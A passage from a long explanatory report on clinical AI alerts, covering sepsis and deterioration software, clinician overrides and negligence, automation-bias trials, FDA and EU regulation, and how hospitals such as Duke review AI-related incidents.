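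These are good arguments for requiring someone to look at the patient, but weaker ones for requiring a treatment, as Hart's case shows. Hospitals can also get results without a mandatory step. At UC San Diego, part of the same university system as Beebe's hospital, nurses decide whether to pass a COMPOSER alert on to the doctor, and deaths still fell after its launch. According to *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, its developers aimed it at patients whose diagnosis was uncertain rather than those whom staff would recognise anyway. None of the sepsis trials compared a compulsory response with an optional one for the same alert, so nobody knows how many patients a mandatory blood test saves.

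Nurses can also influence which tools a hospital uses. Before UC Davis tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, Beebe used her union's contract to request a formal discussion. She and other nurses asked how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts, and she says they got few clear answers. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is more optimistic about sepsis software, which he thinks can connect small changes that a person would miss. But he also says in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) that developers often leave nurses out, and that a hospital redesigning its emergency department should involve a triage nurse.

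### What negligence law asks of the clinician

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent professional in the same role would have done in the circumstances. In England, a doctor can usually meet it by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, provided their view stands up to logical scrutiny. American states word the test differently, but their courts also rely heavily on expert witnesses to say what competent practice was.

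An alert is one of the circumstances considered in judging whether clinicians met the standard of care, and neither following nor overriding it is enough to decide the question. Suppose a sepsis alert appears for the pneumonia patient at 3 a.m., and her nurse and doctor dismiss it. If they examined her, found her improving and recorded their reasons for dismissing the alert, they may have met the standard even if she later develops sepsis. If they dismissed it without examining her, they probably did not. Even then, her lawyers would have to show that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

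Following a bad alert can be negligent too. If Hart had given the fluids despite seeing the catheter, the protocol would have been evidence in his favour, but an expert could have said that a competent nurse would have stopped to ask. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, and they can also be at fault for writing an unsafe protocol. The hospital's liability may protect a nurse from paying damages, but not from discipline by an employer or licensing board.

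In the United States, juries often decide whether care was reasonable, so researchers have tested how the public judges such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story in which a patient was harmed. The software recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. When the software recommended standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, doctors got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) later found that mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if they read that AI had detected it.

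These results suggest that overriding a sepsis alert carries more legal risk than following one. Sepsis alerts usually lead to standard steps, such as a blood test or antibiotics, and an overridden alert leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can show to a jury. If most alerts are false, a clinician who fears a lawsuit may order many unnecessary tests. But participants in these experiments read short scenarios about doctors, without hearing days of expert evidence or deliberating with other jurors. Neither experiment involved a nurse following a hospital protocol.

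### Remedies, and how well they work

To guard against automation bias, clinicians could record their own judgement before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this order with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with the help of a customised GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who answered first scored significantly lower, by 8.9 percentage points.

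This trial fairly tests which order gives better answers when the software is good, but it is poorly suited to measuring protection against bad advice. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources, so a doctor who deferred to it usually did better. A method that makes people keep their own views will look harmful in such a trial, even if it helps when the software is wrong.

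In the trial, the software was also given the doctors' answers when they went first. Its supposedly independent list then included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the software went first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), misleading input from clinicians made all 21 language models tested less likely to rank the correct diagnosis in their top three. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the clinician's answer from the software until both have finished. This problem is smaller with most deterioration scores because the software has no access to the nurse's opinion, though it may use tests prompted by her worry.

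Showing uncertainty has better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and traffic light showing how likely each recommendation was to be right. The researchers calculated these ratings from the judgements of three language models. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

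The result is promising, but the physicians saw errors in half of the cases, far more than they should see with a good model. The ratings also help only if the other models detect the mistake. Three models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and a green light beside a wrong answer could then do as much harm as a convincing citation. For a sepsis alert, a simpler measure would be to display the local positive predictive value next to it. A nurse who knows that 12% of these alerts are right can better judge how much weight to give her own observations, though she may also dismiss more of the correct alerts.

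Many clinicians like the idea of alerts that explain themselves. Beebe wanted to know why the alert had appeared, and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins told Scientific American that software should identify the signals that triggered it. Jabbour's experiment gives reason not to rely on explanations, but it used highlighted X-rays, which are harder to interpret than a list of abnormal results. If Beebe had seen that her patient's white cell count had triggered the alert, she could have told the doctor exactly why it was misleading. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, so a reason that a nurse can verify at the bedside may be more useful than one that only sounds plausible, though that would need its own trial.

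Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, worries that doctors could lose the ability to reason without help, according to *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"), a report on the Israeli news site ynet (שחף, 2026). He has proposed leaving one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. Completing the step would require some thought, unlike pressing a button to confirm a finished answer. But it would also take time, and his own pilot suggests that doctors late in a shift might stop opening the tool.

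Protecting clinicians who override alerts in good faith would address Beebe's complaint most directly. National Nurses United wants nurses to be able to override AI when clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or dismissal. No trial has tested such a rule. Penda did nearly the opposite in Nairobi. It coached and ranked clinicians on unresolved red warnings, and they left fewer unresolved. That pressure was probably useful, because most of the red alerts were sound. Applying the same pressure to an alert that is right 12% of the time would mostly produce unnecessary tests.

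A hospital could test the rule on randomly chosen wards. Nurses there could decline a blood test after examining the patient and recording a reason, and a doctor would review the decision within, say, 30 minutes. The researchers would count unnecessary tests and delayed antibiotics on all wards. They would also need to count how often the doctor reviewed the decision on time, because a nurse who waits two hours for an answer is in the same position as Beebe.

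## What the law requires of advisory software

Whether a nurse can disagree with an alert depends mostly on her hospital's rules. US federal law deals mainly with the software, and the main legal question is whether a program counts as a medical device. If it does, its maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it; otherwise, the maker can sell it without that permission.

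In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A program is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
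3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition is the main justification for the exemption, because a regulator has less need to check the software first if clinicians can check its advice themselves. But the condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so the maker does not have to show that clinicians actually review the advice.

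### How the FDA reads the conditions

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to regulate. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the third condition strictly. The agency reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than to choose that way from a list, and that in an emergency they have no time to consider anything else. Software that gave one answer, or that supported an urgent decision, therefore counted as directing the clinician instead of supporting her. A list of treatment options could meet the condition, but a risk score for a particular disease did not.

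The exemption in the FDA's final guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software was much narrower than the one it had proposed in 2019, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The agency also dropped a plan to leave some low-risk software alone. Arnold & Porter (2022) suggested that the agency may have been reacting to concerns about the accuracy of tools built into health records. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' argument that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote.

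The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The four conditions are the same, but FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reads them differently:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation or risk score | Fails condition 3 | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
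| Urgent decisions | Fail conditions 3 and 4 | Fail condition 4 |
| Routine vital signs | A single reading can pass condition 1; repeated readings are unclear | Readings at separate encounters can generally pass |
| Explaining the method to clinicians | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

The first change matters most because software that recommends a single antibiotic, based on the patient's symptoms and past treatment, can now reach hospitals without FDA review. The old rule could encourage makers to pad a sensible recommendation with poor alternatives. But the maker is the first to judge whether only one answer is appropriate. The software also legally remains a device, so later FDA leaders could start enforcing the rules again. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in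 the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The new policy gives much less relief to urgent software. The FDA will not enforce the rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but it will enforce them if the same program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras explained that a clinician would not have time to consider the basis for the second prediction. Deoras added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth condition. The guidance does not say how many hours make a decision urgent.

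### Three tools, four conditions

This table applies the 2026 guidance to three kinds of tool. Several of the answers are open to argument.

| Condition | Sepsis or deterioration alert | Prescription outlier alert | Language model that explains its concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Depends on how often staff take the measurements | Passes | Passes if it uses only text and test results |
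| 2. Medical information | Passes if condition 1 does | Disputed | Disputed |
| 3. Supports a clinician | Fails, because it gives one specific output | Probably passes | Depends on the wording |
| 4. Independent review | Fails if the decision is urgent | Passes if there is time and the reasons are clear | Disputed |

A sepsis alert is clearly a device, because the FDA names software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of one. The new leniency for single outputs does not change this, because it covers only software that meets the fourth condition.

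Deterioration scores are harder to classify. The guidance treats software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a device, partly because hourly readings form a pattern. The pneumonia patient's nurse switches to hourly observations once the NEWS2 score is high enough, so the same software would seem to stop meeting the first condition when the patient gets sicker. The FDA judges a product by its intended use, so a maker whose score is meant for such patients should expect it to fail the condition. CoMET plainly fails it because it analyses the signal from a heart monitor.

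A maker could still argue that a 24-hour forecast on a passive display leaves time for review. Deoras said that neither use in acute care nor sending an alert by itself makes software a device. The maker's argument is plausible for a display that a charge nurse uses to plan the next shift, but weak for a score that summons a rapid response team, because that score is meant to get someone to the bedside quickly. A program that calculated NEWS2 and paged the team would still seem to fail on urgency, even though the score is transparent enough for a nurse to recalculate in a minute.

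The FDA's list of exempt software includes conventional warnings about drug interactions and allergies, provided that clinicians can review the basis for them. These warnings rely on approved drug labels or other reviewed sources. An outlier alert like MedAware's relies on past prescriptions, which are not an accepted medical reference. The alert's maker could argue that the software's inputs are ordinary diagnoses, drugs and test results, and that the company used past prescriptions only to build the model.

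One of the FDA's examples supports the maker. In it, a tool trained on 100,000 mammography cases counts as a device only because it gives clinicians too little information about its inputs, its training data and the reasons for its advice. A well-documented outlier alert could therefore be exempt. If the alert shows that doctors rarely prescribe gliclazide without signs of diabetes, and that this patient has none, her doctor can check that in seconds.

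Even for a single drug, timing can change whether software counts as a device. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug, is on the exempt list. Software that estimates the chance of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote is a device. Most of MedAware's alerts at Sheba came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, and some of those may have been urgent too.

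The guidance barely deals with language models. Gonzalez and Newberger say it does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, although it lists "AI/ML techniques" once, among methods a maker might describe. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. Deoras said that a language model can meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations.

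That leaves open what counts as the basis. Suppose a model warns that gentamicin has become risky for the pneumonia patient, and links to her latest kidney test, the note about her hearing aid and the drug's label. A pharmacist can check all three. The model passes if the basis is the evidence for the advice, but probably fails if it is the process that produced the advice, because the model's explanation is also generated text and may not reflect that process.

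The guidance supports both readings. Under it, clinicians should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a summary of the general approach is also acceptable. The first reading fits the 2026 text better, since the second would also exclude many other machine-learning tools. But the first reading offers less protection than it seems to. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians gave up a correct answer, a citation had nearly always seemed to support the wrong one.

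### Sepsis and deterioration software that the FDA has reviewed

| Product | FDA decision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | April 2024 | Sorts patients into four levels of sepsis risk |
| eCARTv5 | June 2024 | Predicts death or transfer to intensive care |
| Navoy CDS | Reported August 2024 | Detects sepsis early |
| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device | April 2026 | Flags possible sepsis |

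The FDA created a Class II (moderate-risk) category for sepsis software when it authorised Prenosis's ImmunoScore, because ImmunoScore was a new type of product (FDA (2024) is the order). According to the definition in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, software in this category may sound alarms but must not be the sole factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis. ImmunoScore itself uses 22 measurements and sends no alerts, according to Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool*.

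Later products can take a simpler route, 510(k) clearance, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already legally on sale. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* (2024) reports that eCARTv5 received clearance after 267 days. BioWorld reported the clearance of AlgoDx's Navoy.

Bayesian Health's device is part of TREWS, according to Medical Device Network. CIDRAP's headline, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, overstates the device's novelty, since the FDA had already cleared two other sepsis products. The company claims more narrowly that this is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it.

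Innolitics (2026) reports that in a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, the device flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%) and did not flag 89.5% of encounters without sepsis. The widths of the confidence intervals imply roughly 230 sepsis cases, in which case about one in five flagged encounters involved sepsis. Innolitics also lists a target of more than 80% for the lower end of both intervals. The 74.2% for sepsis cases would have missed that target, so either the FDA accepted the shortfall or the listing is wrong.

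The test measured accuracy, not whether patients did better, so the clearance does not settle the doubts about the TREWS mortality study. It does mean someone outside the company has examined the evidence. Bayesian Health says clearance could also help the company obtain extra payments from Medicare and Medicaid.

### What health record vendors must disclose

A separate federal rule applies to companies that supply electronic health records, whether or not their predictive tools are medical devices. Since the start of 2025, vendors of federally certified record systems have had to disclose how the predictive tools they supply with those systems were developed, trained and validated. These disclosures are often called model cards. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm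 Transparency*.

ASTP/ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, has since proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model cards. Its page *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026. Vendors must keep making the disclosures until a final rule takes effect, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises them not to remove anything early.

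The office justifies the proposed repeal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Hospitals can use a model card when choosing software, even if few nurses will read one during a night shift. The requirement had also been in force for only about a year when the office proposed to remove it.

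The first Epic Sepsis Model illustrates what such a disclosure could achieve. If Epic had disclosed on the card that it identified sepsis from billing codes and that antibiotics were among the model's inputs, a careful buyer would have had two reasons to test the model first. Repeating Epic's own accuracy figures on the card would not have revealed how badly the model would do at Michigan.

### The European Union: a device first, then an AI system

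European law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses, though the FDA exempts much the same kind of software. Under the EU's current device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess products in these classes before the maker can sell them.

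If such a device uses AI, that outside assessment also makes it a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

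The word "authority" is important because the US exemption requires only that a clinician be able to examine the advice. A European hospital policy that forbade nurses to override a sepsis alert, and gave nobody else the power to do so in time, would be hard to reconcile with Article 26. A policy requiring a doctor to approve the override might comply if a doctor were always available. The Act sets no limit on how many patients an overseer can have or how long she can wait for an answer.

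None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before many of the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the device rules provide most of the protection.

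### Can a busy clinician review the advice?

The best argument for independent review is that clinicians may know things about a patient that the software does not, as Melissa Beebe and Adam Hart did. They can then catch errors that no test of average accuracy would reveal. Review also lets useful software reach hospitals quickly, without a regulator examining every reminder and drug warning.

The reply is that clinicians have too little time for the review. The FDA accepts this for urgent decisions, but the same problem can arise with routine ones. At the alert rate of the two Saudi hospitals described earlier, a doctor who ordered 40 drugs in a day would see about 129 alerts, and spending 30 seconds on each would take more than an hour. The FDA would exempt many such alerts because a doctor can review any one of them, even though the doctor's workload includes them all.

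The FDA also has no standard way to find out whether clinicians do the review. Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on what evidence from user testing would show that a product meets the fourth condition.

When urgent software is cleared as a device, someone has already examined its accuracy, but the nurse gets no more time to act on an alert. In its category for sepsis software, the FDA still assumes that a clinician will weigh other evidence, so the nurse has to make the same judgement whether or not the software has been cleared.

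A more realistic approach would divide the work between a hospital committee and the nurse. The committee can study the training data and validation results once, and test the software on local patients. The nurse can then concentrate on what only she can check, such as whether the pulse reading is real and whether something about this patient makes the alert misleading. The FDA interprets the fourth condition to mean that the individual clinician should be able to do both jobs.

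### Utah: renewing prescriptions without a doctor each time

Utah has tried an arrangement in which no clinician reviews most of the software's decisions. The state has a programme that lets it relax some of its own rules while a company tests an AI product, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The software asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and either renews the drug or refers the patient to a doctor.

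The safeguards announced at launch limited the pilot to about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software could act alone, and the company had malpractice insurance that covered the software. These terms may have changed since.

The decision-support exemption does not fit this arrangement because the software does not advise a clinician. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, and Utah cannot waive federal law. It is less clear whether renewing a prescription counts as a recommendation or as practising medicine, which states regulate.

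Renewing a drug that a patient already takes is usually safer than starting one, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment can also come to harm. But 250 reviews are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, the usual approximation for a 95% upper limit). The first 250 reviews also wouldn't cover later changes to the software or its patients, so doctors would need to keep reviewing a random sample for as long as the software was in use.

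## Duke Health: how a hospital reviews incidents involving AI

Regulators review most medical software before hospitals start using it, if they review it at all. After that, hospitals learn about its mistakes mainly from incident reports. A nurse, doctor or pharmacist fills in a form about an error, an injury or a near miss, and the hospital's patient safety staff decide whether to investigate. For a serious event, they usually carry out a root cause analysis, in which a small team interviews the people involved, reconstructs what happened and looks for causes the hospital can remove.

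Incident reporting depends on someone noticing a mistake, but many AI mistakes are invisible to people on the ward. Duke Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, has adapted its reporting system to find more of them.

### Why incident reports miss the software

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but most clinical AI is invisible to them. A patient can tell a nurse that today's tablet looks different from yesterday's, but the pneumonia patient doesn't know she has a risk score, so she can't report that it is too low.

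Staff may not know either. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania state agency that collects incident reports, notes that people can use a device without realising that it contains AI, or follow a bad recommendation that nobody identifies as wrong until much later. When staff do spot a mistake, they may just correct it. In *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a July meeting, the head of Intermountain Health describes a tool that summarised patients' records. A nurse had noted that housekeeping was turning over a room, and the tool wrote that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A doctor who reads that will probably recognise the error and carry on working.

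A missing alert is hard to notice because the screen looks the same as on a quiet night. The Patient Safety Authority describes an example involving pagers rather than AI. At about 10 p.m. on a Sunday, a nurse noticed that her pager, which had worked at 7, was not receiving alarms for a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit and found that none of their pagers worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed. She posted a nurse at the heart monitors until engineers restored the alarms at 12:30. She was able to discover the fault because she knew that her patient should have been setting off alarms, a clue that a nurse doesn't have when a patient's risk score is falsely low.

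A software fault can also affect many patients at once, as Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke's AI evaluation and governance programme and co-wrote the white paper, said at an event reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A program can repeat the same error across patients and clinicians before anyone recognises a pattern, and the pattern is easy to miss if the reports don't name the program.

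### Duke's procedure

Duke manages more than 100 algorithms. Joyce and colleagues recommend that every health system keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools, recording what each tool is for, who should use it and under what conditions, and who is accountable for it. Without an inventory, someone investigating a cardiac arrest might not know that a deterioration score was in use on the ward.

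At Duke, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its use. When something goes wrong, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A member of staff files an ordinary safety report and sets a flag if AI may have been involved.
2. Two people join the usual review of the event: a clinician who understands AI, and a monitor from the AI governance team. They work with the tool's two owners on the root cause analysis.
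3. The clinician records what happened, the cause, how severe it was, and what harm it did or could have done.
4. If the event was severe, the reviewers escalate it to the leaders of AI governance.
5. The two owners carry out the changes that the review calls for.
6. Dashboards show how often AI problems occur and how severe they are, for each tool and location. The committees for AI governance, patient safety and quality use them to look for recurring problems.

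Staff can report lesser problems, such as a confusing screen, to a separate inbox. These reports may give early warning of something worse.

Adding a flag to the existing form is sensible, since nurses are unlikely to fill in a second one. But it relies on the person filing the report to suspect the software. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, whose hospitals have a similar option, told the same event that it was "a weak solution" because staff often blame something else. He said MedStar was working towards testing its AI tools repeatedly instead of waiting for reports. Economou said in March 2026 that Duke was still introducing its flag, and the white paper gives no figures on how many events the flag has found.

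### Why the team that runs a tool should not oversee it

Joyce and colleagues divide the work between a deployment team and a governance team. The deployment team includes someone who knows the ward's routines and someone who knows the software. The team tests the tool locally, lists its risks, and proposes how to monitor it and when to switch it off. The governance team checks this plan and can ask for changes. The two teams should share no members if possible.

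The main reason is that people find it hard to judge their own work. Suppose a doctor has spent two years persuading her hospital to adopt a deterioration score and has chosen its alert threshold. If a patient dies after scoring just below that threshold, she has a strong motive to conclude that the threshold was reasonable and the ward staff were slow. She may be right, but the patient's family and the ward's nurses would have little reason to believe her.

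The tool's owner still has to take part in the review because she knows best how the tool is supposed to work. Under Duke's procedure, the owners supply that knowledge and the reviewers, as Economou described it, make their own determination. This protects against a biased conclusion only if the reviewers can get the records themselves instead of relying on the owners' summary.

### An invented incident

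Suppose the pneumonia patient is in a hospital with 300 ward patients and a deterioration score that triggers an alert when it reaches 60. At 22:00, an update to the laboratory's computer system breaks the feed of blood results to the prediction software. Doctors can still see her new results in her record, but the software keeps using the last ones it received, which are from 14:00 and nearly normal.

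At 00:30 a new blood test shows that her kidneys are failing. At 02:00 her nurse notices that she is breathing faster and phones the doctor on call, who is busy with another patient. He sees that her score is 46 and asks the nurse to repeat the observations in an hour. Her heart stops at 04:10.

| Time | Score on the screen | Score with the correct blood results |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 38 | 38 |
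| 00:30 | 41 | 63 |
| 02:00 | 46 | 71 |
| 04:00 | 52 | 80 |

The nurse reports the arrest but doesn't set the AI flag, because no alert appeared and she has no reason to think of the software. Duke's procedure could miss this incident at the first step. A hospital could prevent this by having its safety staff retrieve the score history after every cardiac arrest or unplanned move to intensive care on a ward that uses the tool, even if no one set the flag.

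The history alone wouldn't reveal the fault, so the reviewers need to rerun the score. Kaiser Permanente's model misses about half of cases even when everything is working, so one low score before an arrest is not unusual. The reviewers first give the same version of the model the inputs it had that night and get 46 for 02:00, which confirms that the software calculated correctly. Then they give it the correct blood results and get 71. The alert should have appeared at 00:30, three hours and 40 minutes before the arrest.

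To do this, they need records that an ordinary review would not collect:

| Possible cause | How to test for it | Records needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rerun the score with correct inputs and see whether it is still too low | Model version, recent changes, score history | The model would have sent an alert |
| Data | Compare what the software received with the patient's record | Every input, with the time staff measured it | The blood results were out of date |
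| Workflow | Trace where the score went and who was supposed to act | Alert log, log of who opened the screen, hospital rules | Nobody was monitoring the feed, and the screen did not show the age of the results |
| Human decision | Ask what each person knew at the time | Notes, phone log, interviews, reason for any override | The doctor had seen a low score and did not open the new results |

If someone had dismissed an alert, the reason they gave would matter most. A nurse who wrote "doctor already at bedside" made a different decision from one who clicked the first option on the list to clear the screen.

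The four causes overlap. Addressing only the last, by reminding doctors to check more carefully, would probably not prevent the next incident. This doctor could have found the kidney result in a few seconds, but Ratwani described simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends a method called RCA2 (root cause analyses and actions), which ranks remedies partly by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. By that standard, the best remedy here is for the software to hide the score and warn the ward when blood results stop arriving.

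The committee also has to check the other patients, because the feed failed for everyone. Recalculating that night's scores for all 300 patients shows that four others should have triggered an alert. Staff had already called for help for three of them. The fourth is still on her ward with a score of 66, and a doctor needs to see her immediately. If she recovers, her case may count as a near miss that nobody would have reported without the recalculation.

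Without an arrest, the hospital could have found the fault much faster by counting incoming data than by noticing missing alerts. At Kaiser's rate of about one alert a day for every 35 patients, the hospital should expect about four alerts in 11 hours. If alerts occur independently, a working system would send none in about one in 50 such periods, so 11 hours without one is suspicious but easy to overlook. If the laboratory normally sends 100 results an hour, half an hour without any is a clear sign of a fault.

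The rerun shows that staff would have received the alert, but none of the evidence proves that it would have saved her. In the St. Louis trials, alerts made no visible difference to deaths. In an honest report, reviewers would call the broken feed a contributing cause and say they don't know whether she would have lived had it worked.

### When to pause the tool

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide before launch what would make them pause a tool, and how staff will work without it. They don't suggest specific limits. These rules would be a reasonable start for a deterioration score:

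| What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data for many patients | Hide the scores at once and tell wards to rely on NEWS2 |
| Serious harm, and nobody can yet rule out a fault affecting others | Pause until someone has checked the inputs and the version |
| Alert rate or accuracy outside agreed limits after an update | Go back to the earlier version |
| So many false alerts that nurses cannot answer them | Raise the threshold or pause |
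| One missed patient, with correct data and performance as expected | Keep the tool running and record the case |

A score left on the screen after its data have failed may be worse than no score, because a low number can reassure a doctor, as it did in the example. The person on duty at night therefore needs the authority to hide the score without waiting for a committee. Hospitals should also be able to pause a model without proof that it has become less accurate, as Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020.

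Pausing a useful tool can also harm patients. If a programme prevents three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, as Kaiser's study estimated, a month's pause in a hospital with 1,000 ward patients a month could lead to about three more deaths, unless staff found those patients some other way. The replacement routine therefore matters as much as being able to turn the tool off. Before restarting the tool, the hospital should send the missing results through it, confirm that the recalculated scores are right, and record who approved the restart.

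### American guidance and certification

Duke designed its procedure for its own use. The closest the United States has to a national standard is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a membership group that includes health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. Their guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, checks for risk and bias, and training. It advises hospitals to record AI incidents in their existing systems and to keep their boards informed about AI's results and possible adverse events.

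The guidance differs most from Duke's procedure in encouraging hospitals to send details of incidents, without names, to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. If two other hospitals had already reported losing their laboratory feeds after the same update, the pneumonia patient's hospital could have checked its own feed. But reporting is voluntary, and the guidance leaves each hospital to work out how to carry out a review.

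CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks in May, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers a hospital's governance, data management, work on risk and bias, monitoring, and training, but does not approve individual tools. Incident reporting had its own heading in the guidance but is not one of these five areas, although monitoring may include it.

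Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement lists the policies and processes that the Joint Commission evaluated, but gives no figures on incidents found or harm prevented. A certified hospital has shown an outside body that it has a system for managing AI, but a patient can't conclude from this that the sepsis alert on her ward is accurate. Hospitals may also want the certificate for legal reasons. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* that it could serve as evidence of responsible practice in litigation, and that hospitals without a comparable system may face closer scrutiny.

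Bryan Health, another American health system, focuses on whether to adopt a tool. Joyce and colleagues describe a workgroup that decides which proposals need a full review. Five smaller groups, covering clinical care, technology and security, law, quality, and data analysis, each have a 12-question assessment. The workgroup combines their findings into one risk profile for the staff who will introduce the tool. Someone in the clinical or data group could well have asked what the deterioration score does when blood results stop arriving. Bryan was still working out how to monitor tools after launch, so its process complements Duke's but could not replace it.

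The people who review an AI tool before launch also need the power to reject it. At CommonSpirit, a 150-hospital system with 260 active AI tools, a 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses, according to AHA. Judging how strict the committee is would require knowing how many proposals it considered.

### England's safety officers

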